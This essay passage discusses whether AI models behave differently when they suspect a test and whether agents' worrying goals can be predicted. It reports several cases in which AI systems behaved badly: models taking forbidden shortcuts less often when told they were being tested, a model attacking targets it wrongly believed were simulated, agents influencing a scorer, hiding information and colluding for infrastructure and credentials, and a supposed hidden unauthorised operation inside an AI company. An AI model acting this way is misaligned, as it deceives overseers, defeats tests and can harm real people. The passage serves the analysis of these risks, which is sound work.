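A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. A small and tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs with the line and 34 per cent without it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. An openly labelled test would therefore be a fair guide to Fable 5.1's behaviour without the label, but would understate Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts almost fivefold. The line may have changed more than the model's estimate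 of how likely it was to be in a test, since it also suggests that somebody cares how the model behaves.

Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice in 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 audit records it examined. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, behaviour in tests would predict behaviour in use, even for a model that recognised every test.

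Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. A system that thinks everyone it deals with is simulated may see no reason to avoid harming them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. This false belief doesn't seem to have caused the attacks, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

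This counts against explaining the attacks by the model's beliefs alone, but not conclusively, because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from the belief it acts on during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation isn't real. This seems right, since a model that accepts bad arguments that its targets are simulated could also accept them in real use.

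Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in testing, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may disappear there if it came from awareness of the test.

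### How much does ignorance of values matter?

Some forecasters think they can predict an AI system's most worrying behaviour without knowing its final goals, because many goals call for the same means. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's findings as strong confirmation of earlier predictions. The agents' tasks varied widely, yet two-thirds of the 100 agents in the table wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company within six months. She thinks another increase in ambition and cooperation as large as the last one could make agents try hard to keep such an operation going.

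The incident is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks. Nearly all the agents wanted to get past the same scorer, so they did not represent the range of possible goals. Some also ended their own runs early to help others, which we would not expect if survival were useful for almost every goal. But many of these agents expected to fail anyway, so they may have given up little by stopping.

On the opposing view, training makes goals largely predictable. Developers don't draw goals at random, and if they reward a system for passing tests, we should expect it to try to pass tests. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly argues that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do so. Their willingness to help each other may also have come from training. A researcher told METR's team that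 the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, though the team did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

Giving such an explanation afterwards is easier than making the forecast. Cotra studies AI systems professionally, yet she guessed the wrong motive and was surprised that the agents were willing to make sacrifices for one another. Knowing what a developer rewarded narrows down the possible goals, but it wasn't enough to predict which ones these agents would act on.

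Both sides can accept that an AI system gets its goals from training and many of its means from instrumental reasoning. They disagree about how much a change in training would change behaviour. We could test this by giving systems with different training the same opportunities. In peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, in about 30 per cent. This suggests that training makes a substantial difference, unless Fable 5.2 was better at recognising the tests.

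Even a forecaster who trusts training has reason to worry about being wrong, because the choices of identical copies don't average out as a crowd's do. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that training has given a system a goal that makes it take a certain shortcut at every opportunity. Among 1,000 copies, there is a 95 per cent chance that none will take the shortcut and a 5 per cent chance that all will. The expected number is 50, the same as for 1,000 people who each independently have a 5 per cent chance of taking it, but a company that could cope with 50 shortcuts might not survive 1,000.
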